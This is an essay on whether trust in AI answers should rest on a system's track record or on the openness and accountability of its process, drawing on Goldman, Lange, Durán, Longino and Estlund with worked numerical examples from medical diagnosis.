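# Process legitimacy versus track record as grounds for trusting AI answers

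## What it means to grant epistemic authority, and the two grounds for it

To grant a source epistemic authority on a subject is to treat its word as a strong reason for belief, because the source is better placed to know. Many people grant this authority to doctors, encyclopedias and weather services, and AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language are acquiring it. Two main grounds have been proposed for granting it to AI systems. The first is track record, meaning how often a system's past answers were right. The second is process legitimacy, meaning whether outsiders can inspect the process behind the answers and whether somebody is accountable for its errors.

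Two sources answer factual questions. Source A answered 97% of 1,000 test questions correctly, but nobody outside the company that makes it knows how it works. Source B answered 92% of the same questions correctly. Its maker publishes its rules and its sources, names the people responsible for its answers, and corrects errors on appeal. Which source deserves more trust, and for what?

Someone who has many questions similar to the test questions, and no time to challenge the answers, should use A. They can expect about 30 wrong answers per thousand from A and about 80 from B, and a gap that wide over 1,000 questions is very unlikely to be due to luck. Appeals would bring B level with A only if users spotted 50 of its 80 errors and the maker fixed all 50, but people who ask because they don't know the answer are badly placed to spot a wrong one.

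The choice looks different to a person whose benefit claim depends on one answer. From A's overall figure of 97% alone, the claimant can't tell whether the 30 errors are random or cluster in cases like theirs, and if A gets their case wrong, they have nobody to take it up with. B is more likely to be wrong, but the claimant can read the rule it applied, look up the source and demand a correction.

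### Authority, deference and reliance

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, quotes the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority. On his definition, a source is a recognised authority relative to a particular person, domain, time and goal, such as finding out whether something is true. The person must correctly believe that the source is able and prepared to help them reach that goal, and the source must have this ability because it is in a "substantially advanced epistemic position" compared with that person.

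A system that reads chest X-rays can therefore be an authority for a patient but not for a senior radiologist, and being an authority on X-rays does not make it one on drug doses. The word "correctly" also rules out a charlatan with a million followers. People can be mistaken in granting authority, so they need grounds for doing so.

A machine may not fit this definition, because being "prepared to help" sounds like a state of mind, and some accounts require an authority to have beliefs and to communicate its reasons. Lange finds it compelling that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, and takes this as a reason to reject the accounts that require beliefs. This doesn't quite follow, since people can treat something as an authority when it isn't one. Either way, people still have to decide whether to trust AI answers. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic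 Authority* that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority without anyone having to show that it is an expert, and that "scientific instrument" and "expert" may not be exclusive categories in its case.

To defer to an authority is to believe what it says because it says so, without settling the matter oneself. Deference need not be unconditional. According to Lange, users should withhold or revisit it when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not take into account. Some philosophers hold a stronger view, called preemption, that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons instead of being weighed with them.

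Relying on a thing is also different from trusting someone. A climber relies on a rope. If it snaps, resenting the rope would make no sense, though resenting the manufacturer might. Trust in the fuller sense is placed in someone who knows that others depend on them and who owes those others an explanation after a failure. AI systems don't fit neatly into either category, because their answers read like a person's testimony, but only the people and companies behind them can owe anyone anything.

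Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, take the fuller sense as their model. They draw on philosophical work in which trustworthy testimony requires both competence and responsiveness to the situation and needs of the people who depend on it. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but does not by itself warrant reliance; users must also be able to inspect, question and contest an output. For example, a user may accept a correct answer after looking at the evidence, or because the interface made it look authoritative. A study that records only whether users accept correct answers and reject wrong ones would score both cases the same. Their framework is a proposal about what ought to count, and they offer no validated way of measuring it. They also restrict it to settings where outputs shape what people believe and treat as settled, so it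 doesn't cover the many more modest uses where it is enough to rely on an output as one relies on a rope.

Authority over belief is also separate from permission to act or decide. A hydrologist may be the best authority in the county on whether the river will flood but have no power to order an evacuation. A judge's ruling binds even people who are sure it is mistaken. Evidence that a diagnostic system is right more often than doctors bears directly on whether to believe its diagnosis, but permission to start treatment without a doctor's signature also depends on what the patient has agreed to and who is liable for harm.

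### Track record and process legitimacy

A track record is the measured history of a source's right and wrong answers, judged against independently established answers called the ground truth. Reliability is the share of a source's answers that are true on a stated kind of question, and the reference class is the set of cases used to compute that share. Source A is 97% reliable on a reference class of 1,000 test questions. A track record can also show calibration, which is how well a source's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated source makes with 80% confidence are true. Calibration can matter as much as reliability. If A had marked its 30 wrong answers as doubtful, its users could have looked those up elsewhere.

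The production process is everything by which an answer comes about. For an AI system it includes the training data and the training itself, the written rules its developer sets, any sources it retrieves, its reasoning, and whatever review and correction follow. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is known as a reasoning trace. A source has process legitimacy when its production process is directed at truth, open to inspection, open to challenge and answerable for error. (Political theorists use "legitimacy" for the right to rule. Here it concerns only a claim to be believed.)

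A process can have some of these four properties and lack others. An astrologer may publish the method, sign the horoscopes and reconsider any that a client disputes, but the process still lacks truth-directedness because the method does not tend towards true answers. Transparency means that outsiders can see how an answer or a system came about. An anonymous group that releases an AI model together with all its training data is transparent, but users have nobody to hold responsible. Accountability requires an identifiable party who must justify the answer, correct errors and bear consequences. A bank can be accountable for its credit decisions while keeping its scoring formula secret. Contestability means that the people affected can challenge an answer and have it reconsidered. A manufacturer that answers to a regulator but ignores its customers' complaints is accountable without being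 contestable.

Source B is transparent, accountable and contestable, but its published rules don't guarantee that following them leads to true answers. The best evidence that it does is its 92% score. So the two grounds are less separate than they look in the example, and a defender of process legitimacy who cares about truth will also want to see some track record.

### The layperson and the two experts

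The problem of whom to believe is much older than AI. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato, who had Socrates wonder whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In Goldman's version, a layperson faces two putative experts who contradict each other. The layperson has no opinions on the subject that they trust enough to judge the experts by, and lacks the time or ability to become an expert before choosing. Goldman asks whether they can still be justified in preferring one expert to the other, and lists five kinds of evidence that might justify them.

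Laypeople can listen to the arguments the experts give. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth laypeople cannot judge, so the argument seldom justifies its conclusion to them directly, though it may do so indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never rebuts any in return, that is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Speed and smoothness are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness can have both. They are weaker still for a language model, which can write fluently whether or not it has the facts right.

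They can ask how many other experts agree. How much this adds depends on whether those experts judged for themselves, and Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Put some illustrative numbers on it. Expert X asserts a certain claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, so X's word favours the claim by a ratio of 3 to 1. A second expert, Y, who is equally good and reaches a view independently, raises the ratio to 9 to 1. If Y is a blind follower who repeats whatever X says, the ratio stays at 3 to 1. It also stays there if Y echoes X only 80% of the time, provided that Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. Y's agreement counts for something only if

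P(Y agrees | X asserts the claim, and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts the claim, and it is false).

By the same reasoning, five AI models that learned from much the same text may be worth a good deal less than five opinions.

Credentials are a third kind of evidence. Goldman treats them as a special case of agreement, since they show that established members of a field found a candidate's knowledge and methods satisfactory. Signs of interest and bias are a fourth kind. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Outsiders find it much harder to detect a bias that a whole field shares.

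The fifth kind is the experts' past record, which Goldman thinks may be the layperson's best source of evidence. One objection is that scoring an expert's past answers requires knowing the right answers, which a layperson doesn't. Goldman replies that a statement is esoteric only from a given position, and positions change. In 2000 hardly anyone could say, except by guessing, whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right in advance must have some way of knowing that others lack, and laypeople can infer this without learning what it is. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see whether the mechanic's remedy works, and luck is an unlikely explanation when the expert had to pick one remedy out of thousands.

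Track records also support some of the other evidence, because once laypeople have verified a few experts by their results, they have reason to give weight to the people those experts trained and the colleagues they vouch for. But Goldman concedes that laypeople will only occasionally know the records of the experts they are judging. A juror, for example, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

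All five kinds of evidence on Goldman's list bear on which expert is more likely to be correct. Published rules and sources, like those of source B, would help a layperson assess the arguments and perhaps the biases. The list does not include whether an expert is obliged to correct a mistake or compensate the person it harmed, and such an obligation is a large part of what B's maker offers.

### Checking the answer itself

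People don't need to trust a source when they can check its answer. The clearest cases are in mathematics, and a recent one is the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the rule maps into itself. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (a space with well-behaved lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On December 2, 2026, the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

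Reputation had been a poor guide here. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in January 2013 and withdrew it after a gap came to light within days. Per Enflo, who in the 1980s had helped settle the same question for the wider class of Banach spaces, also claimed the opposite answer in a paper he posted in 2023. His claim was wrong, even though his track record on this kind of question would be hard to better.

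The new proof comes with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and two external checking programs accepted the main theorems. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that outside auditors rebuilt the Lean proof in isolation and ran it through three separate checkers, which all passed it. When the auditors deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, the proof failed, as it should.

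A checker confirms the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means the same thing as the paper's prose. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes small differences between the two versions, including a factor of two in one estimate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can change a written proof's meaning when translating it into Lean, so a successful check does not show that the written proof is correct. For the invariant subspace result, this worry is mostly about the exposition. The reader has to compare only the theorem's short statement with the original question, and Go Check Yourself unfolded the statement's definitions and found that it matches the Hilbert-space problem.

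Few answers permit anything like this. Lean needs every step spelled out, including those mathematicians skip, and only a tiny fraction of mathematics has been written that way. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that formalizing this one proof took 11 days of work by dozens of AI agents, 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens (the chunks of text a model produces). The effort required is falling, and the same company reports that agents running on three consumer subscriptions formalized another major theorem in three days.

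Outside mathematics, no amount of effort will prove that a patient has sepsis or that a tenant will win in court, because there are no axioms from which either follows. People can check some everyday answers without a proof, by running a program or looking up a quotation, but checking often takes the skill or time they lacked when they asked. Sometimes the check comes too late. A hospital may learn from next month's biopsies which of a system's scan readings were right, which doesn't help a patient who had to decide this week but does give the system a track record for later patients.

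## The argument that proven reliability is enough

Someone who picks source A over source B purely because it scored 97% is relying on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People consult a source of answers in order to get true beliefs, and nothing else matters.
2. If a source has a better record than they do on some kind of question, believing it will give them more true beliefs than relying on their own judgement.
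3. Once they know the record, inspecting the source's workings adds nothing to their grounds for belief.
4. So a good enough record is sufficient.

Anyone who values openness or accountability for its own sake will reject the first premise. The other two premises are about how to find the truth, and they could be false even if people cared only about truth.

### Replacing one's own reasons

The second premise leaves open what people should do with their own opinion after hearing from a better source. On the preemption view, they should set it aside entirely. This view began as a theory about action. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate for people if following its directives helps them act on the reasons that apply to them better than following their own judgement would. Two business partners who take a dispute to an arbitrator gain nothing if each then reweighs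 the arguments and obeys the ruling only when they like it. The ruling has to replace the considerations behind it. Linda Zagzebski extended this view to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*.

Lange traces the track-record argument, the main case for preemption, to both of them. If an authority is right more often than I am, then every time I depart from its verdict I replace a better judgement with a worse one. Compromises, such as splitting the difference, also move me away from the more reliable source.

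A numerical example shows how much of this argument is correct. A doctor in a small clinic must judge whether patients' wrists are broken. An AI system that reads X-rays is right 95% of the time and the doctor 70% of the time, on broken and sound wrists alike. Half the patients have a fracture, and the doctor and the system make their mistakes independently.

Out of 1,000 patients, the AI and the doctor will agree on about 680, and both will be right on 665 of those. They will disagree on about 320, with the AI right on 285 and the doctor right on 35. A doctor who always follows the AI will be right about 950 patients. A doctor who follows their own view in a random half of the disagreements will be right about 825.

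So the track-record argument is right about which answer to choose but wrong about how confident to be. When the doctor and the AI agree, the AI is right in 665 cases out of 680, or about 98%. When they disagree, it is right in 285 out of 320, or about 89%. A doctor who sets their own opinion aside would be 95% confident both times and would miss that the AI is about five times as likely to be wrong after a disagreement, which is useful to know if a second X-ray is cheap.

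Bayes' rule shows when the doctor's disagreement should change which answer we trust. Taken alone, the AI's reading gives its answer odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the doctor's reading gives the doctor's answer odds of 7 to 3. When they disagree, we divide the first odds by the second, so the odds that the AI is right are 19 ÷ (7/3), or about 8 to 1. The doctor's answer becomes more likely than the AI's only if the doctor is more than 95% reliable on this case. Suppose the doctor has an old X-ray, which the AI never saw, showing the same line on the bone, and that judgements based on such evidence are right 98% of the time. The doctor's answer then has odds of 49 to 1 against the AI's 19 to 1, which gives it a probability of 49/68, or about 72%.

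| Doctor's reliability on this case | Chance the AI is right if they agree | Chance the AI is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 97% | 93% |
| 70% | 98% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 50% |
| 98% | 99.9% | 28% |

Several weaker opinions can together count as much as one strong one. If three colleagues who each read X-rays independently and with 70% accuracy all contradict the AI, they still don't outweigh it, but four just about would.

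### Preemption or total evidence

Philosophers including Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy reject preemption in favor of what they call a total evidence view, which treats an authority's word as a weighty reason to add to the reasons one already has. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Jäger objects that when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps even for the same reasons, preemption would have that person stop relying on good reasons. Dormandy argues that people who have good reasons for a belief but don't use them lose some of their justification for it, and that using all of one's reasons can lead to the truth at least as well as preempting does. The clinic example supports them on confidence, since the doctor's independent agreement raises it from 95% to 98%.

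But those gains depend on the doctor's errors being independent of the AI's, and defenders of preemption have a good reply. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that learning an authority's view typically gives a layperson reason to think it rests on a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. Weighing that evidence again would then count it twice. Suppose the doctor sees only what the AI sees, and agrees with it 72% of the time whether it is right or wrong. The doctor still scores 70% overall, but the AI's answer is now 95% likely to be right whether or not the doctor agrees. The doctor has become something like Goldman's blind follower, whose support adds nothing. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the factual question of whether the user knows or notices anything that the authority hasn't already taken into account.

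Defenders of preemption also have to account for authorities who go badly wrong. If a doctor whose advice used to be sound prescribes thousands of pills a day, the patient should not swallow them. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption even against outrageous expert judgements, and holds that laypeople should not use their own reasons about the subject matter when they have expert testimony. A total evidence view explains more simply why the patient should refuse the pills, because the patient has very strong evidence against taking them. Lackey worries about whole communities, because people who have learned to set their own reasons aside have little left with which to notice that they are following the wrong authority.

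I think the total evidence view is the better account of what to believe, but preemption is often the better rule to follow, because people are bad at telling the cases where they are 98% likely to be right from those where they are 70% likely. In the clinic, a doctor who feels sure in every disagreement and always overrides the AI is right only 70% of the time, the same as without it. Overriding improves accuracy only for someone who can pick out disagreements in which they are right more than half the time, and in the average disagreement the doctor is right about one time in nine.

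### Lange and Hauswald on deferring to AI

Lange calls an AI system that merits this kind of deference an "artificial epistemic authority". The term, in the plural, is also the title of a 2025 article by the philosopher Rico Hauswald. According to Lange, Hauswald thinks an authority is something better placed than others to provide reliable knowledge. On a functional account like this, a system qualifies mainly by having a good enough record, and it doesn't need to have beliefs.

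Lange accepts that some AI systems qualify, and sees why preemption might look especially attractive for them. A system that reads scans doesn't get tired, and in a narrow field it may be far more accurate than its user. He still rejects preemption for AI because he thinks the usual objections are stronger there. Users who watch a system succeed repeatedly may assume that its answer already accounts for whatever they know. Human experts tend to hesitate or contradict themselves when a question is beyond their competence, and Lange thinks AI systems give no such warning. A doctor who replaces their own reasoning with a bare output also has no reasons for the resulting diagnosis. The last two points fit an image classifier better than a language model of 2026, which can express doubt and will give reasons on request, although those may not be the reasons that produced its answer.

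His alternative is to defer by default, with the four exceptions described earlier, each of which changes the clinic's numbers. If the question lies outside the system's validated domain, or the system has shown bias or recurring errors, the doctor can no longer assume it is 95% reliable. If a comparably reliable authority disagrees, the two cancel out, leaving the question at 50–50 when both are independent and 95% reliable. And if the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, they may be like the doctor with the old X-ray.

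Lange calls this a total evidence view, but in ordinary cases it is hard to distinguish from preemption. A doctor with only a 70% hunch meets none of the four conditions, so they defer to the AI, and the rule does not make them any less confident than if they had agreed with it from the start.

He also hopes that conditional deference will keep experts in practice, since they have to stay alert for the exceptions. It may, but he offers no evidence. If the doctor's skill slips from 70% to 60%, the table shows that a disagreement lowers confidence in the AI only to 93% instead of 89%. At 50%, the doctor's opinion is worthless as a check. Lange thinks few current systems easily meet his standard, which includes ongoing reliability checks and some way for users to detect the exceptions. He says narrow medical-imaging systems come close.

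### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has done the most to work out how people could be justified in believing an AI system whose workings they can't see. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) uses Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on whether its result is justified. Nobody can go through the computation behind an AI system's answer line by line, as mathematicians can with a proof.

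One remedy for opacity is a second program that explains the first, for example by showing which features of a mole led to a diagnosis of skin cancer. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that users then need a reason to believe the second program's account of the first. This is a good objection to that remedy, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly, or to a developer publishing the training data. Mishra (2021), also a reliabilist, argues in *Transparent AI* that Durán and Jongsma conflate different types of opacity and so underrate some methods of transparency.

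Their own solution, computational reliabilism, does not require looking inside the system. It adapts Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Nico Formanek illustrate the idea in *Grounds for trust* (2019) with two espresso machines that have each just made a good cup, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. The reliable machine's next cup is more likely to be good.

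The hard part is to tell which kind of machine one has. Durán and Jongsma list four "reliability indicators":

- verification and validation, which compare a system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of how somebody built it;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
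- expert knowledge.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, sorts a longer list into three groups: technical performance, the quality of the scientific practice built into the system, and the debates through which research communities accept or reject it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds complementarity, the gain when a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. The clinic example suggests that this gain may be hard to achieve, because without special evidence the doctor's 70% never improves on the AI's 95%.

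Several of these indicators concern how people built and vetted a system, so computational reliabilism is not a pure track-record view, as Durán himself says. He treats reliability as a system's propensity to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, and a past score as only part of the evidence for it.

Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure called AUC. Durán reads this as being right about 95% of the time, but AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photos. Durán still denies that anyone was justified in believing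 its classifications. He argues that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and that accuracy in sorting photos, however high, can't make facial traits a scientific basis for it.

A defender of track records can reply that the score showed only that the network could sort that set of photos, and that a fair test on new people from many places might well have exposed the problem. I find this convincing but incomplete. Nobody would think to demand the wider test without knowing something about where the photos came from and what the labels meant, and that is knowledge of the production process.

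The Ariane 5 rocket, which Durán discusses in his 2025 article, is an even clearer case. Its guidance software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4 and in all testing for the new rocket. About 37 seconds into the first flight, the rocket broke up and destroyed itself. The software could not convert a 64-bit number representing horizontal velocity into a 16-bit one because the value was too large. Engineers had reused the code without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. Formal verification would have caught the error, which the software's track record did not reveal.

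Durán brings up the rocket to answer an objection from Humphreys. Humphreys argues that a single error can be serious enough that people should stop considering a system reliable, even if its percentage score hardly changes. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the reliability indicators is inadequate, incorrect or missing. That may save his own theory, but it means giving up the third premise, because the indicator missing for Ariane 5 was an inspection of the code.

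### Replies to Durán and Jongsma

The *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which published Durán and Jongsma's article, also published several replies. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out an apparent inconsistency. The article's abstract says that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but a later passage calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing a system's reliability. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, repeat that their approach is an alternative to transparency and does not require anyone to examine the algorithm's inner workings, but they don't explain the passage.

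Véliz and colleagues also point out that reliability can decay. They imagine a diagnostic system that has correctly learned to expect severe cancers among patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may keep diagnosing severe cancer in that area at the old rate, which would now be too high. Better record-keeping might not expose the error. Once surgeons have removed a tumour, nobody can observe whether it would have harmed the patient, so the mistaken diagnoses may be recorded as successes. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised controlled trials would reveal the overtreatment.

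Benjamin Lang, a bioethicist at New York University (not the Lange discussed above), accepts that opacity alone doesn't make a system less worthy of belief. But he argues in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap* that opacity can make mistakes harder to correct. Hospitals reduce errors by finding and changing their causes, and they may be unable to do this if the cause lies inside a system that nobody can examine. A system that is 97% accurate will then go on harming the other 3% of patients. Retraining may help, but it may take many more repetitions of the same mistake, and it may never work.

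Lang somewhat overstates the difficulty, since investigators can look for patterns in a system's errors without examining its internal workings. But they need enough errors to find a pattern, and each error involves a patient. His point also shows a gap in the original argument, because inspecting a system may improve its future answers even if it gives no further reason to believe the current ones.

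Durán and Jongsma concede that trusting a reliable algorithm's output does not settle how to act on it. If an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both could say they were putting safety first. Véliz and colleagues think belief and action are harder to separate, because a system that recommends chemotherapy may have a value judgment about pain and longevity built into it that neither doctor nor patient can see. In their response, Durán and Jongsma agree that how such systems should be used in clinical work is an open question. They ask that doctors at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the quality of the input data.

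### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The best examples in favour of relying on results alone come from medicine, and the philosopher Alex John London used them in a 2019 article. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though it is still uncertain why it works. London sees no reason to require more than careful trials for a diagnostic system if they are enough for a drug. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) responds to this argument.

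London also thinks that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to gentler operations on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory made sense, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of a benefit that makes up for the risk.

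This shows that people can be justified in relying on something that nobody can explain. But London wants regulators to confine each system to the specific tasks for which tests have validated it, a much stricter standard than trusting a chatbot on any subject because it does well on average. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information. When a hospital updates its diagnostic model, the old test results may no longer apply.

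Hatherley and colleagues challenge the assumption that greater accuracy leads to better health. A more accurate system can do patients less good if doctors ignore it, and experts are prone to reject an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, especially if they find it opaque. They cite a study in which some pathologists wanted an AI system only to point out suspicious areas, and did not mind if it wasn't very accurate. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that there has to be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because simple models often perform about as well as opaque ones on the structured data common in medicine.

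In cases where Rudin is right, London's dilemma disappears. The critics' other arguments are reasons to measure how patients fare when real doctors use the system. If an opaque system also did better on that measure, most of their objection would be gone. They have shown that diagnostic accuracy is the wrong record to look at, but not that a record can't be enough.

### Indifference to truth

Some critics think that language models can't be authorities however well they score, because they are indifferent to truth. Developers first train a model to predict text, and a plausible falsehood may serve that purpose as well as a fact. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called talk produced without concern for the truth "bullshit", and on this view a model's answers are bullshit even when they are correct.

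Even if AI models don't care about the truth, that is a weak objection to relying on a good record. Thermometers don't care about the truth either, and people are right to believe them. Developers can also train models further on whether their answers are correct, and people can measure the error rate whether or not training instilled a concern for truth.

The charge is stronger against calling an AI system's output testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, notes that testimony is usually defined as requiring an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. It counts Hauswald among those who revise such concepts to suit AI, and argues that the revisions do little to settle the important questions. It proposes treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, the way a scientist uses a model, without claiming that they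 are.

Indifference to getting things right could also matter on questions that the track record doesn't cover. A person who cares about being right has a motive to say "I don't know" when a question is beyond them, whereas a language model will give that answer only to the extent that its training makes it do so. Testers can measure this in a particular model by asking it questions it has no way of answering and counting how often it responds with "I don't know."

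## The argument that the process must be open and answerable

Someone who prefers source B, whose maker publishes its rules and corrects its errors, to the more accurate source A could have either of two arguments in mind. One is that openness and accountability are signs of true answers. This evidential claim runs:

1. A source's record often leaves it unclear how reliable the source is on the question at hand.
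2. Fewer mistakes survive when outsiders can inspect and criticise how a source reaches its answers, and when somebody has to answer for errors.
3. So openness and accountability are evidence that an answer is true.

The other argument is that people have a right to openness and accountability whatever the error rate. This independent claim runs:

1. Whoever uses a source's answers to decide what happens to other people has power over them.
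2. People have a right to know how others use power over them, and to challenge it, even if those others use it well.
3. A record of right answers, however good, does not let them do either.
4. So openness and accountability matter even when everybody knows how reliable the source is.

If careful tests showed that open sources make as many mistakes as closed ones, the evidential claim would be false, but the independent claim would be unaffected.

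### Criticism as a route to truth

Why would criticism weed out errors? The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, starts from the fact that theories always go beyond their data. The data may show only that two things occur together, while the theory states that one causes the other, and scientists bridge the gap with background assumptions. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin pill have fewer heart attacks. Researchers who assume that pill-takers otherwise live like everyone else will conclude that the pill works. Researchers who suspect that pill-takers also exercise more will draw a different conclusion from the same figures. People seldom notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, so Longino's remedy is criticism from people with other points of view. She sets four conditions that a community must meet before its consensus qualifies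 as knowledge:

- **Venues.** There are publicly recognised places for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- **Uptake.** The community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
- **Shared standards.** Critics and defenders appeal to public standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- **Tempered equality of intellectual authority.** Consensus must come from a discussion that includes all relevant perspectives, and must not come from political or economic power. Longino adds that this does not give everyone an equal say on every matter regardless of training or past record.

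A single company would struggle to meet these conditions. Source B's maker has published standards, and its appeals desk is a venue of sorts, but there would be no uptake if the staff turned down every appeal. Because the maker alone decides which appeals succeed, B's answers may depend as much on who owns the system as on who had the better argument.

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes makes a related case for a general audience in *Why Should We Trust Science?* Kuykendall (2022) traces her position to Longino's view that objectivity is a social achievement. Oreskes bases trust in science on scientists' sustained engagement with the world and on the way they vet one another's claims through peer review, arguments at conferences, and tenure, which she compares to a plumber's licence. She doesn't think trust can rest on a single scientific method, because there isn't one, or on the character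 of scientists, who may be as venal or incompetent as anyone else. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deliberately recruits authors from many countries and backgrounds, and Oreskes thinks such diversity helps a group find the truth as well as being politically useful.

Oreskes also appeals to science's track record. Just as people ask friends to recommend a plumber, they can look to its long history of successful predictions, medicines and technologies. Without that history, there would be little reason to think that scientific vetting leads to the truth.

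But the track record here belongs to the vetting procedure, which makes the evidential claim useful. A finding published this morning has no record of its own, but the procedure that vetted it does. The same could be true of an AI model released this morning. How much this should raise anyone's confidence depends on how often false answers pass the same checks.

Some false claims do get through. Andrew Wakefield's claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism appeared in 1998 and was debunked 12 years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002). The same entry notes that scientists repeat only some experiments and take many results on trust. In large physics experiments, as the philosopher John Hardwig observed, no single participant fully understands the evidence for the result, because each depends on the work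 of other specialists. So "open to inspection" can't reasonably mean that one person must be able to inspect everything, because much of the best science would fail that test.

### Being right and being in charge

The independent claim needs a different kind of support, and much of it comes from political philosophy. Some people surely know better than others what a government should do, but it doesn't follow that they may rule. In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2008) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy".

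Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose one faith is true and has consequences for how a country should be run. Its followers would be the experts, and if experts should rule, they should rule even over people who mistakenly doubt that faith. Estlund thinks these doubts block the believers' claim to power, because a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. These exclude the views of the crazy and the vicious but include those of many people who are simply wrong.

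The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he writes that someone who can accurately say "because I know best" has a much more satisfactory answer than someone who can accurately say "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability is close to a circular defense of democracy.

Caplan's point is strong wherever people can check who knows best. Reasonable people dispute which religion is true, but hardly anyone disputes that the best chess programs play better than people do. An AI system with a good public record on questions whose answers can be checked might therefore pass Estlund's own test. Estlund's argument works best where people can't agree on what would count as a right answer.

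Estlund also criticizes people who value a procedure only for its fairness. If all that matters is that everyone has an equal chance to influence the result, a country could replace its elections with a coin toss, since nobody would have any influence over it. Nobody would accept this, and Estlund concludes that people expect a procedure to do better than chance at reaching good decisions. The same objection applies to the astrologer who publishes the method and hears every complaint.

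Estlund's own view, epistemic proceduralism, takes the jury trial as its model. After a proper trial, even if the jury got it wrong, a jailer must not free a convicted prisoner, and neighbours must not punish someone who was acquitted. The verdict has this force partly because trials tend to convict the guilty and spare the innocent, but trials don't have to be the most accurate method available. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way.

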